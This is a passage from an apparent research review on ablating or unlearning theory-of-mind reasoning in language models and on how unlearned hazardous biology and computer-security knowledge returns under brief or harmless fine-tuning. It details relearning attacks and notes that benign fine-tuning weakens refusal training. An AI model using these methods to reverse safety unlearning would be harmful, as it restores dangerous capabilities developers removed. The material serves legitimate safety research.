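Only three of the eight ways of selecting units had a clearly or marginally larger effect than the control ablation on both mental-state reasoning and pragmatics. Two used the false-belief stories and one used the bargaining games. Disabling the units that responded to irony and deception had no more effect than the control, even though pragmatics tests contain a lot of irony. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this puzzling. The method may have selected units that respond to some other difference between ironic and literal remarks, such as tone.

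### Entity tracking

In a follow-up with 13 of the models, Tsvilodub and colleagues tested entity tracking, the ability to keep track of where things are. The model reads a description of what several boxes contain and must name the contents of one. The task involves no people. For most ways of selecting units, including the three that worked best, switching off the belief units hurt performance on entity tracking more than on anything else they tested. Performance on analogies, such as matching *clothing* and *jacket* with *bird* and *pigeon*, fell less or showed a different pattern.

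Imperfectly matched controls could explain part of this. A false-belief story involves an object that moves, while one of the controls only describes a woman's raincoat and boots. Comparing the two would pick out units for tracking objects as well as units for tracking beliefs. But this can't explain the result for the bargaining games, where the belief question and the control question follow the same story. That result is better evidence that models use some of the same units to track people's thoughts and the contents of boxes. It also fits with the OLMo 2 models learning to follow objects before beliefs.

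The overlap with pragmatics would be a bigger problem for a developer. Tsvilodub and colleagues had already tested 48 intact models and found that those with better mental-state reasoning were also better at pragmatics (a correlation of 0.68). A model's mental-state score predicted its pragmatics score better than its grammar and inference scores did. An assistant that lost both abilities might take "Could you open the file?" as a question about what it can do rather than a request.

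### Following a belief through the network

Other researchers have traced individual steps in belief reasoning. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B and two other models stories in which, for example, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The models then had to say what Bob believes the jar contains.

As it reads, the model labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance. At the word "beer", it stores the labels for Bob and the jar. When the question mentions Bob and the jar, the model uses their labels to look back for the matching drink and retrieves the label "first drink". It then looks back again with that label and retrieves the word "beer". Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback.

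They tested this account by copying the model's activity from one story to another. In one test, the right answer to the original story was "coffee", its second drink. They copied in activity from a story about other drinks, where the answer was "tea", the first drink. When they copied it from the middle layers, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story, so at that point it had stored only the drink's place in the order. When they copied activity from later layers, the model answered "tea", which is the result expected if the activity encoded the word itself.

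The model uses a further step to track what the characters can see. If the story says that Carla can observe Bob, the model attaches another label to that sentence and later uses that label to bring information about Bob into its answer about Carla. Without this step, the model answers that Carla doesn't know what is in the jar.

Prakash and colleagues relate the first two lookbacks to the general way models keep track of things and their properties. Disabling them would probably leave a model unable to say who filled the jar. The step for what characters can see is a more promising target, because it deals with who knows what. But Prakash and colleagues did not test how disabling it affects the model's other abilities, and a model might use the same kind of lookback whenever one sentence affects how it should interpret another.

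### Separating a belief from its content

A model also has to distinguish what a character believes from what is true. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two 7-billion-weight models. The classifiers could identify both the main character's belief and the true state of affairs. The survey also reports that a model's representation of the true state is fairly stable, but its representation of another person's belief can change with irrelevant differences in wording.

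Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, went on to ask which part of the activity marks a belief as a belief. Their models read, for example, that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red, then completed either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". One component, which the researchers call the value slot, holds the colour. A pattern trained to change the model's answers about Anna's belief also changed its answers about the real cup, 89 to 95 per cent as effectively, so belief and reality share this slot. They have separate routers, which act at the end of the question and select which colour the model reports.

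Steele and colleagues then deleted the belief router with the same kind of calculation that Kim and colleagues used to delete the refusal pattern, but with eight directions instead of one. In OLMo-2-7B, correct answers about beliefs fell from 95.6 per cent to zero, and the model tended to give the real colour instead of the believed one. Three-year-olds make a similar mistake when they say that Maxi will look in the drawer. Deleting a mismatched router or eight random directions changed the results by less than one percentage point. In another model, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced".

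This study is far cleaner than either ablation study, but it covers much less. Its stories are a sentence or two long and mostly about colours. Steele and colleagues point out that they did not test whether a model can predict what someone will do. They also did not check whether a model without the router could still understand a hint, follow a conversation or keep track of several boxes.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion study by the same researchers, gives a reason to expect side effects. It examined sentences about what is true in a painting, what was true yesterday and what would be true if things were different. All of these describe something other than present reality, as a belief can. In three models with about 3 billion weights, a pattern trained to control one kind of sentence also controlled the others, with an average effectiveness between 0.71 and 0.89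 on a scale where 0 is the effect of a random pattern and 1 is full control. Belief was no more separate from hypotheticals than from the other kinds. If deleting the belief router also damaged the model's handling of these other sentences, the model would get worse at history and planning.

The same study also found that models had separate routers for "Alice believes" and "Alice used to believe", and that neither router affected answers about the other phrase. This suggests that a developer might be able to delete one router without disabling others. But it also suggests that a model could have many routers for different kinds of belief, so that deleting the obvious one would leave the others working.

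### Shared machinery or blunt tools

The collateral damage may have occurred because mental-state reasoning shares so much of the network with the rest of language understanding that nobody could remove it cleanly. Alternatively, mental-state reasoning may have its own parts of the network, which the ablation studies disabled along with many others.

The results of Wu and colleagues do little to decide between these readings, because disturbing how a model represents word order would hurt belief reasoning under either one. The bargaining-game results favour shared machinery, since even a closely matched contrast led to units that matter for entity tracking. But zeroing whole units also disrupts processes unrelated to beliefs, because a model spreads each pattern over many units and each unit contributes to many patterns. The large effect of the control ablation shows how much damage zeroing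 units does by itself.

The circuit studies suggest that each reading is right about a different part of the process. Models seem to store the content of a belief the same way they store any other fact in a story, so removing that mechanism would do severe damage. They seem to use a more specific mechanism to select a character's version of events over the real one. Steele and colleagues note that a study of the stored value alone would find no separation between belief and reality. An experiment can therefore miss a separable component if it examines the wrong part of the process.

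The most useful next experiment would be to delete the belief router and ask the model the four kinds of question suggested for testing unlearning. If it failed the questions about false beliefs but still answered those about outdated photographs correctly, that would be good evidence that it has separate machinery for beliefs. Researchers should also delete the photograph router and check that the model can still answer belief questions. The first result alone would be weaker evidence, because belief questions may be harder, in which case any damage to the model would affect them first.

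If the model could still work out what the customer with the orange light wants, the router would probably handle only reported beliefs, and deleting it would leave much of the model's mental-state reasoning in place.

Researchers could also compare methods at equal strength. They would adjust each method until it lowered accuracy on false-belief stories by the same amount, beyond any decline on the matching true-belief stories, and then measure the losses in entity tracking, pragmatics and general knowledge. If more precise methods kept reducing those losses, most of the damage so far would be due to imprecise methods. If the losses levelled off well above zero, belief reasoning would probably share parts of the network with those other abilities, and a developer who removed it would have to accept the remaining losses.

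## How unlearned knowledge returns under fine-tuning

Even a developer who accepted those losses might not remove the ability permanently. Brief fine-tuning has repeatedly restored most of what a model had unlearned, in one case using only five documents. Nearly all of this evidence concerns factual knowledge, mainly about biology and computer security.

### Suppression and erasure

A model that fails a test after unlearning may have lost the knowledge, or the knowledge may still be in its weights but no longer affect its answers. Xu and colleagues use the term behavioural suppression for blocking an answer while leaving the knowledge recoverable. Suppression might be enough for a chatbot available only through a website. It is a poor safeguard if the developer publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service, because others can train the model further.

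Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define erasure by what the weights reveal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 and a model had learned that year instead. If unlearning erases the date, the final weights should come out the same in both cases, apart from the random variation between training runs. In symbols,

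I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the true answer, θ is the trained model's weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Checking directly whether unlearning removed knowledge from a model would require training many models on altered versions of the training data. Researchers instead use relearning attacks, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model on a little data and test it again. If the model regains the knowledge much faster than a model that never had it could learn it, unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge.

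Lee and colleagues showed that two models can give almost identical answers and still differ in how quickly they learn a skill. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until their outputs were nearly indistinguishable. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. The researchers found the same pattern with multiplication and division.

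Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not require erasing knowledge that is hard enough to recover. But nobody can try every way of recovering it, so developers tend to overestimate how well they have hidden it.

### Telling recovery from fresh teaching

Li and colleagues published the WMDP questions and RMU together in March 2024. RMU appeared successful when judged by those questions, but by October two teams had shown that most of the knowledge was still there. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) restored most of the hazardous capability of a model treated with RMU by fine-tuning it on ten unrelated examples. Deeb and Roger then designed a test to answer the objection that relearning attacks might simply teach the removed material again by fine-tuning on it.

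The researchers divided a set of facts into five groups of 157 and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all five. They then fine-tuned it on four groups and tested it on the fifth. They chose facts that don't help anyone guess the rest. For example, knowing when the World Health Organization was founded doesn't help anyone guess the year in which people first climbed Everest. If a model trained on the first date can then give the second, the second must have still been in its weights after unlearning. This fine-tuning attack works because unlearning suppresses all the facts in a similar way, so reversing the suppression for some tends to reverse it for the others.

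The researchers fine-tuned and tested the models with multiple-choice questions, and practice at such questions can raise a score by itself. They therefore compared each unlearned model with the original model after the same practice:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after fine-tuning) / (original model's accuracy on the fifth group after the same fine-tuning)

The three unlearning methods tested were RMU, a form of gradient ascent, and training on wrong answers. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method when unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5 per cent. The rate exaggerates recovery a little, since a model that had lost all the knowledge would still guess a quarter of the answers correctly.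 If the original model got 60 per cent right, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 42 per cent (25 divided by 60), still far below 88 per cent.

Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years to check that the fine-tuning had not taught the missing facts. A model that had never seen these people before was trained on four groups of them and scored at most 31.2 per cent on the fifth, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

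The only favourable result for unlearning came when the researchers taught a model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate stayed below 35 per cent for gradient ascent and training on wrong answers, though it was high for RMU. Facts that a model has recently learned by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Experiments that use invented facts could therefore make an unlearning method look more durable than it would be in practice.

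A low recovery rate would not prove erasure either. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering four groups of facts might leave the fifth hidden. To try to create a difficult case of this kind, Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the first. They also made it keep other invented birthdays, so it could not suppress the whole subject. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten from 98 to 35 per cent, and fine-tuning raised it back to 83 per cent.

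This test does not work for skills. Training a model on some programming problems makes it better at others even if it had never programmed before, so improvement on new problems would not show that the skill had survived unlearning. Deeb and Roger, who give coding as their example, left skill-based questions out of their version of WMDP. To test a skill, researchers need a comparison model that never had it, as in the experiment with Korean.

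### Recovery under a fixed amount of fine-tuning

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared a wider range of methods. It gave each unlearned model the same fine-tuning, five passes through 50 documents from the forget set. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the WMDP biology questions and on a test of general knowledge. NPO is negative preference optimisation, the milder variant of gradient ascent.

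| Unlearning method | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after fine-tuning | General knowledge, after unlearning | General knowledge, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.8% | – | 65.7% | – |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% | 64.6% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% | 28.7% |
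| Obliviate | 70.0% | 70.7% | 65.9% | 66.7% |

RMU, its adaptive variant and NPO lost almost all their effect after fine-tuning. Gradient ascent seems to have resisted the attack, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model could no longer answer general questions either. The attack barely raised the score of the model treated with Obliviate, another recent method, because with these settings Obliviate had removed nothing. Ranking methods only by the gain from fine-tuning would make these two failures look the most robust. A relearning result is hard to interpret without the scores before and after the attack and some measure of general ability.

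Fine-tuning also reversed side effects of unlearning. RMU had lowered accuracy on a small set of ordinary biology and virology questions from 77.5 to 60 per cent. Training on the hazardous documents brought it back to 77.5, so RMU had apparently suppressed this ordinary knowledge too, rather than erasing it.

Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much unlearning had changed the model's sensitivity to the forget set. They used squared gradients, much as Wu and colleagues did to find the weights that belief stories depend on. Across 11 unlearned models, those with larger changes tended to recover more (a rank correlation of 0.65), partly because models that had hardly changed had nothing to recover. Even so, a large change inside a model is not evidence that the knowledge has been erased.

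These results come from attacks of a single strength, and the researchers expect a stronger attack to recover more knowledge from every model. The same method can also affect models differently. The RMU settings that worked on Llama had no effect on the larger Qwen3-32B. A third model, Zephyr-7B, also collapsed under gradient ascent but regained an average of 16.5 percentage points on the biology and computer-security questions after fine-tuning.

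### When harmless text restores knowledge

Unlearned knowledge can return even when the fine-tuning text is about a different subject. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made Zephyr-7B unlearn hazardous biology and computer security together. They used a variant of RMU that adds a fixed random pattern to the model's activity on the forget set. They then fine-tuned the model on five documents from one subject and tested it on both.

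| Fine-tuning after unlearning | Biology questions | Computer-security questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 25.3% |
| Five biology documents | 59.0% | 33.6% |
| Five computer-security documents | 58.1% | 42.3% |
| Original model, for comparison | 63.9% | 43.3% |

Fine-tuning on five documents about computer security restored 84 per cent of the lost accuracy in biology. Those documents cannot have taught the model any virology, so, like Deeb and Roger's test, this result is strong evidence that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge rather than erased it. Fine-tuning on biology documents restored 46 per cent of the lost accuracy in computer security. A single round of unlearning had probably added the same pattern for both subjects, so undoing it for one undid much of it for the other. The results might have been different if a developer had removed the two subjects separately.

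Dang and colleagues also replaced the random pattern with patterns related to concepts such as truthfulness or positive sentiment. These versions withstood fine-tuning on the five biology documents much better, scoring 25.3 and 29.1 per cent afterwards. But when the researchers cancelled the change in activity that unlearning had caused, the scores rose to 62.8 and 63.8 per cent. The knowledge was almost entirely intact, although it would have seemed lost from the five-document test alone.

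Harmless papers from the same field also restored the knowledge, but up to 1,000 samples of ordinary Wikipedia text did not. This seems to conflict with the findings of Łucki and colleagues, who needed only ten unrelated examples. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also mentions evidence that training a model for an unrelated task can accidentally undo unlearning.

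Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation that goes some way towards reconciling these findings. Each weight in a layer multiplies one of the layer's inputs. During fine-tuning, the size of the correction to a weight is proportional to that input:

correction to W_ij ∝ (error signal at output i) × x_j

If input x_j is zero whenever the model reads the fine-tuning text, fine-tuning doesn't change the weight W_ij. A text can therefore reverse unlearning directly only if it activates inputs whose weights unlearning changed. A general biology paper probably activates many of the same inputs as a paper on dangerous viruses, while an encyclopedia article about a castle activates fewer of them. Wikipedia was also the retain set in Dang and colleagues' experiment, so unlearning had already trained the model to process such text as it did before, and further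 training on it would have had little to correct.

Which weights a text uses therefore matters more than whether the text is harmless. A text that shares no facts with the forget set can still use the weights that unlearning changed, particularly if the model uses those weights for many purposes. In one experiment, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but that result may not hold for the other text that a developer's customers will use.

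Chen and colleagues tested how fine-tuning on harmless text affected models that had learned facts about invented authors and then unlearned some of them. They scored, from 0 to 1, how readily a model reproduced the forgotten text. For comparison, they gave the same fine-tuning to a model that had never trained on the forgotten authors. These are the averages for a model with 1 billion weights.

| Fine-tuning text | Model unlearned with RMU | Model never trained on these authors |
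|---|---|---|
| None | 0.105 | 0.064 |
| Other invented authors | 0.412 | 0.063 |
| The forgotten authors | 0.420 | 0.081 |
| Both | 0.742 | 0.071 |

Fine-tuning on text about other authors restored almost as much knowledge as fine-tuning on text about the forgotten ones. The comparison model hardly improved under any of the attacks, so the fine-tuning was too brief to teach the facts from scratch.

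Harmless training can weaken other safeguards too. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a chatbot can make it less safe even when the person doing it doesn't intend to. The same explanation may apply, because training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests affects how it responds to requests in general, so further training on almost any set of instructions and answers is likely to involve the same weights.

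### Making unlearning harder to reverse

If fine-tuning can only move weights that its text uses, a developer might make unlearning last by changing the weights that matter for the forget set and little else. Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a score that predicts how well an unlearned model will resist an attack, without anyone having to carry one out. They call it the forget-retain alignment gap:

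gap = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

where

- D lists the squared change that unlearning made to each weight;
- F lists how important each weight is to the forget set relative to the retain set, which for W_ij is its size times the average strength of its input on forget text, divided by the average strength on retain text;
- R lists the reverse, each weight's importance to the retain set relative to the forget set;
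- cos is cosine similarity.

The gap is large if unlearning mostly changed weights that the forget set uses and the retain set doesn't. Earlier researchers had proposed a simpler predictor, the total distance between the old and new weights. Across 30 unlearned models, fine-tuning tended to restore less knowledge in models with higher scores on either measure, but the rank correlation was stronger for the gap (−0.78) than for distance (−0.36). Distance is a weaker predictor partly because random damage also moves weights a long way.

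The gap mainly distinguishes methods that delete weights from methods that train the model further, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it ranks the further-training methods only roughly. It is a useful warning sign for a developer, but it doesn't replace testing the model with an attack.

Chen and colleagues also used the idea to build a pruning method, which sets the chosen weights to zero. On WMDP's computer-security questions, pruning lowered the score of a model with 14 billion weights from 58.3 to 42.9 per cent. Fine-tuning on retain text, which contained nothing hazardous, left the pruned model's score at 41.7 per cent but raised an RMU model's score from 47.9 to 55.2 per cent. Pruning also lowered the model's MMLU score from 78.8 to 66.8 per cent, and fine-tuning restored only about a third of that loss. In experiments with invented authors, where the fine-tuning text included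 the forgotten material, the pruned models recovered some of it, but less than the other models did.

In a study published in May, Xiao and colleagues investigated why unlearning can be reversed. They split a model's activity on the forget set into principal components, which are independent patterns ranked by how much they vary from one text to another. Unlearning mainly altered the few dominant components that account for most of the variation, and a relearning attack often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. The many minor components changed less during unlearning, but their changes were more likely to last.

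A simplified mathematical model of training gives the share of the change that an attack reverses in component k as roughly

1 − e^(−c·σ_k²·T)

where σ_k² is the component's variance, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. Suppose c·σ_k²·T is 3 for a dominant component. The attack then reverses 95 per cent of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3 per cent. By the same formula, however, an attack a hundred times as long would reverse 95 per cent there too, so targeting minor components would delay recovery without preventing it. Xiao and colleagues argue that in a long attack the corrections to minor components tend to cancel out, which would keep an attacker from rebuilding them reliably.

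Their method removes the dominant components before calculating the forget term, which steers the changes towards minor components. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's procedure, which fine-tunes the model on some questions and tests it on others. The table gives results for computer security. MLP breaking unlearns by training some of a model's layers to produce outputs unlike their original ones. CIR, an earlier technique, removes dominant patterns from the weight updates themselves.

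| Method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

With the best combination, the model kept only about a fifth of its original advantage over guessing after the attack and had lost almost no general knowledge. But most of the improvement came from CIR. Adding minor components to RMU alone changed the result by less than a percentage point. A different attack might recover more, as happened with the models that withstood Dang and colleagues' five documents.

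### Distilling an unlearned model

Lee and colleagues instead replaced the old weights through distillation, in which a new network, the student, learns to reproduce the predictions of an existing one, the teacher. Developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models. The experiment with Korean suggested that a student starting from random weights learns what its teacher does, without acquiring abilities that the teacher has but doesn't show. Lee and colleagues therefore made the teacher unlearn a skill first, then distilled the teacher into a new network of the same size.

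In experiments with arithmetic models, fine-tuning quickly restored multiplication and division in models that had only been through unlearning. The distilled models relearned them much more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as a model whose training data had never included either. That is a demanding comparison, because models trained on filtered data resist relearning far better than ordinary unlearned ones.

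The result depended on the teacher. RMU had removed multiplication and division less cleanly than MaxEnt, and distilling the RMU model gave less protection because a student can only be as selective as the predictions it copies.

Training a fresh network costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of discarding it. They replaced its weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN

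where N is random noise of the kind used to start a new network, and α and β control the amount of damage. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, for example, each weight keeps 40 per cent of its value and gains a little noise. The damaged network then learns to copy the undamaged one until it has regained at least 95 per cent of its performance on the retain set, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

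More damage made the unlearned skill harder to restore, but the damage took longer to repair. Korean became harder to relearn even at a damage level (α) of 0.2, while arithmetic did so only at 0.55 or above. At its strongest, the method matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. It also required labels for only a tiny sample of the pretraining data, rather than all of it as perfect filtering does. The compute saving is smaller for developers who have not yet trained a model, because they must first make the unlearned teacher.

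The evidence for larger models is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of the method to Gemma-2-2B, shrinking its weights by a quarter without adding noise. This made hazardous knowledge harder to restore under seven kinds of attack than MaxEnt or RMU alone did. But the model's MMLU score fell by an average of 4.88 per cent, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between robustness and general ability. The researchers blame the short repair, which used text equal to 0.015 per cent of the original pretraining corpus. They expect a company with more data and compute to do better, but have not shown this.

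Distillation also depends on the teacher's predictions revealing as little of the skill as possible. The students were trained on text that included Korean, or multiplication and division, but their teachers' predictions on that text contained almost no useful information about those skills. It would be harder to keep a student from learning a skill that also affects predictions about ordinary text, as belief reasoning probably does.

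## How mental-state reasoning in particular could return

Nobody has tested whether mental-state reasoning returns after it is removed from a model. The closest evidence comes from training or prompting intact models to do better on belief tasks. It suggests that the ability could return through ordinary product training, a small set of belief questions, a helpful prompt, or step-by-step reasoning that uses skills the developer left in place.

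### Ordinary fine-tuning

A developer who has removed mental-state reasoning from a model still has to turn the model into a product, usually by fine-tuning it on requests paired with good replies. A good reply to the customer with the orange light doesn't suggest another restart, so training on it rewards the model for considering what the customer has tried and wants. Thousands of such examples might unintentionally restore the ability.

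So far, researchers have measured this kind of accidental recovery mainly for knowledge. In *BLUR* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, harmless data restored more of the forgotten knowledge when it overlapped more with the forgotten text.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of the recovery to similar sentence structure, which can have this effect even when the subject matter differs. Training on text with similar syntax changes a model's weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten text would. If the same is true of skills, unlearning false-belief stories would be easy to undo, because ordinary text contains similar sentences. Customer complaints, for example, are full of sentences like "I left the parcel with my neighbour and went to work", which is built much like the first line of Maxi's story.

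However, ordinary text may teach a model little about false beliefs. For *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that generates stories and tracks what each character knows. When the program combined events at random, at least 78 per cent of the stories contained no differences in belief between characters. Fine-tuning worked best when every training story contained such a difference. Routine product training might therefore restore a model's sense of what customers want well before it restored the ability to track false beliefs. If unlearning had only suppressed that ability, though, much less data might be enough to restore it, because the model would not have to learn it again.

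### Training on belief questions

Someone who wanted to restore the ability could train a model on it directly. Sclar and colleagues used their program to search for stories that models get wrong, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 questions. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, did this with 3,200 questions about 900 stories. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights in two ways: supervised training, which gives the model the right answer, and reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt each question several times and then makes the successful attempts more likely.

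In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model with reinforcement learning to see whether such gains carry over to other tests. The table includes their results from training on 900 questions from FANToM, which uses conversations that people join and leave. ToMi has short stories like Maxi's, and OpenToM has longer ones.

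| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues, 79,700 questions | ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| | HI-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| | FANToM, strict scoring | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Lu and colleagues, 3,200 questions, supervised, 7 billion weights | ToMi | 55% | 81% |
| | HI-ToM | 52% | 87% |
| Sarangi and Salam, 900 questions | FANToM, same type of question | 27% | 92% |
| | FANToM, answers as lists of names | 43% | 41% |
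| | OpenToM | 59% | 60% |

Trained on only 800 questions, Lu and colleagues' model still reached 77 per cent on ToMi and 82 per cent on HI-ToM. An attacker could generate that many questions with a program. But when Sarangi and Salam's model learned to answer one type of question about a conversation, it got no better at answering a different type about the same conversations.

The models may also have learned shortcuts. When Sarangi and Salam trained a model on HI-ToM questions with up to three layers of belief ("Where does Anna think Ben thinks Carl thinks the ball is?"), it scored 73 per cent on one layer and 94 per cent on four, which it had not been trained on. A model that worked through each layer should do worst on four. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a likely explanation. In HI-ToM, the answer is nearly always wherever the object was when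 the first person named in the question left. Using that rule alone gives the correct answer to 95 per cent of all the questions, and to 99 per cent of those with three or four layers.

This casts doubt on the high HI-ToM scores in the table too. Lu and colleagues themselves suspected that models could pass these tests without simulating anyone's mind. Their supervised training also reduced scores on school mathematics almost to zero, while reinforcement learning left them nearly unchanged.

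Training works better on data that have been checked for shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues checked eight datasets and used the four that passed to train a 7-billion-parameter model, using reinforcement learning and having it write out its reasoning. Training only on questions about one person's beliefs raised its score on OpenToM's questions about beliefs about beliefs from 46 to 74 per cent. Training on OpenToM also raised its score on Sclar and colleagues' stories from 62 to 71 per cent. A targeted dataset can therefore teach something fairly general, at least to a model that already has part of the ability.

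Training on Sclar and colleagues' stories raised HI-ToM scores in their own study but lowered them from 44 to about 35 per cent in a study by Zhong and colleagues. The two teams used different models and training settings, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

All of these models had some mental-state reasoning to begin with. Llama-3.1-8B answered 68 per cent of the ToMi questions correctly before the extra training, so that training may mostly have made it use an existing ability more reliably. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, which studies models trained to reason before they answer. These models handled altered stories and prompts better, and the researchers attribute this to finding the right solution more reliably rather than to a new kind of mental-state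 reasoning. The results in the table may therefore overstate how quickly a model without the ability would learn it.

Reinforcement learning especially needs something to build on. Lu and colleagues' method compares 16 attempts at each question with their average score. If all 16 are wrong in the same way, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the question. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

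1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶

This is 15 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent, but only 0.16 per cent when *p* is 0.01 per cent. A model that almost always named an object's real location would therefore produce very few correct answers to learn from. Supervised training avoids this problem by supplying the answer, so an attacker would probably start with it.

### A helpful prompt

A prompt can improve mental-state reasoning without any training. In *Constrained Reasoning Chains for Enhancing Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models*, Lin, Chan and colleagues (2024) told models what a belief is and that beliefs and desires determine actions, then had them write down what a character perceives, believes and wants before predicting what the character would do. When the character had a false belief, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 35.5 per cent with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 77.0 per cent, and GPT-4's from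 87.5 to 96.5 per cent.

Those models are now old. The prompt worked because they already had the concept of belief. It defines a character's belief as what the character believes about the environment, which would be little use to a model that had lost the concept.

The same is true of the method in *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026). Models were asked to write an if-then rule before answering, but the rules still mention beliefs. For example, one rule might be that if Noor believes a pitcher contains oat milk, she will make the latte with it. Writing the rules raised average accuracy from 45.5 to 52.4 per cent without training, and reinforcement learning raised it to 74.2 per cent.

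Worked examples and summaries of who knows what have given less clear results. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) used recordings of a game in which one player guides another across a map, but the two players have different maps. A model had to decide when to check that both players meant the same landmark. It was scored from 0 to 1, with penalties for both missed and unnecessary checks. An untrained Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.41 with a summary of what its own player could tell about the situation and 0.35 without it.

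Five worked examples raised the score to about 0.5, but random examples did as well as ones chosen to illustrate misunderstandings. A model that checked every time scored 0.60. The examples may therefore have made the model check more often without helping it judge what the players had understood.

A model could also use another model's reasoning. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the reasoning that their best reinforcement-trained model had written about questions with four layers of belief. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 30.5 to 91.8 per cent. When they deleted the final sentence of the reasoning, which often contained the answer, accuracy still reached 77.3 per cent. In a team of AI agents, one that lacks mental-state reasoning might be able to rely on reasoning written by another, much as the filtered biology models could use facts from a prompt. Nobody has tested this with a model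 that has lost the ability.

### Working it out from general skills

In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) divided false-belief tasks into two steps. A model first had to identify who witnessed each event, then predict what a character would believe. On two tests, eight models averaged 78 and 93 per cent on the first step. They did much worse on the second step when the belief was false, even when given a correct list of witnesses.

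Jung and colleagues added a simple program that deletes every event the model labels as unwitnessed by the character. The model then answers the question from what is left. This improved the model's results, especially on questions about false beliefs.

Maxi's story shows how little the method requires. The first step is to list the events and note whether Maxi was there:

| Event | Was Maxi in the kitchen? |
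|---|---|
| Maxi puts the chocolate in the cupboard. | Yes |
| Maxi goes out to play. | Yes, until he leaves |
| His mother moves the chocolate to the drawer. | No |
| Maxi comes back for the chocolate. | Yes |

The next step is to delete the row marked "No", which leaves a shortened story where the chocolate is in the cupboard. The final step is to apply the rule that people go where the object is in their own shortened story, so Maxi goes to the cupboard.

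The list of events, the rule for deleting some of them and the answer contain no mental-state terms. Predicting what Maxi's mother expects him to do requires applying the rule twice, first to keep only the events she was there for, and then to keep only those that he was there for too.

None of the removal methods would reliably prevent this. A model needs to keep track of people and objects, delete some sentences and answer a question about the rest. Developers want to keep all of these skills. The outdated photographs in the proposed retain set would even give it practice at answering from an old record. Deleting the belief router that Steele and colleagues found might not help either, because the last question is only about where the chocolate is in a short story.

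A user could supply the missing rule in one sentence. A model might also learn it on its own, since Rabinowitz's network learned something similar from agents' movements alone. Reinforcement learning on any task that depends on other people's actions would reward a model for learning the rule. These are inferences, because Jung and colleagues tested intact models that had already learned a lot about people.

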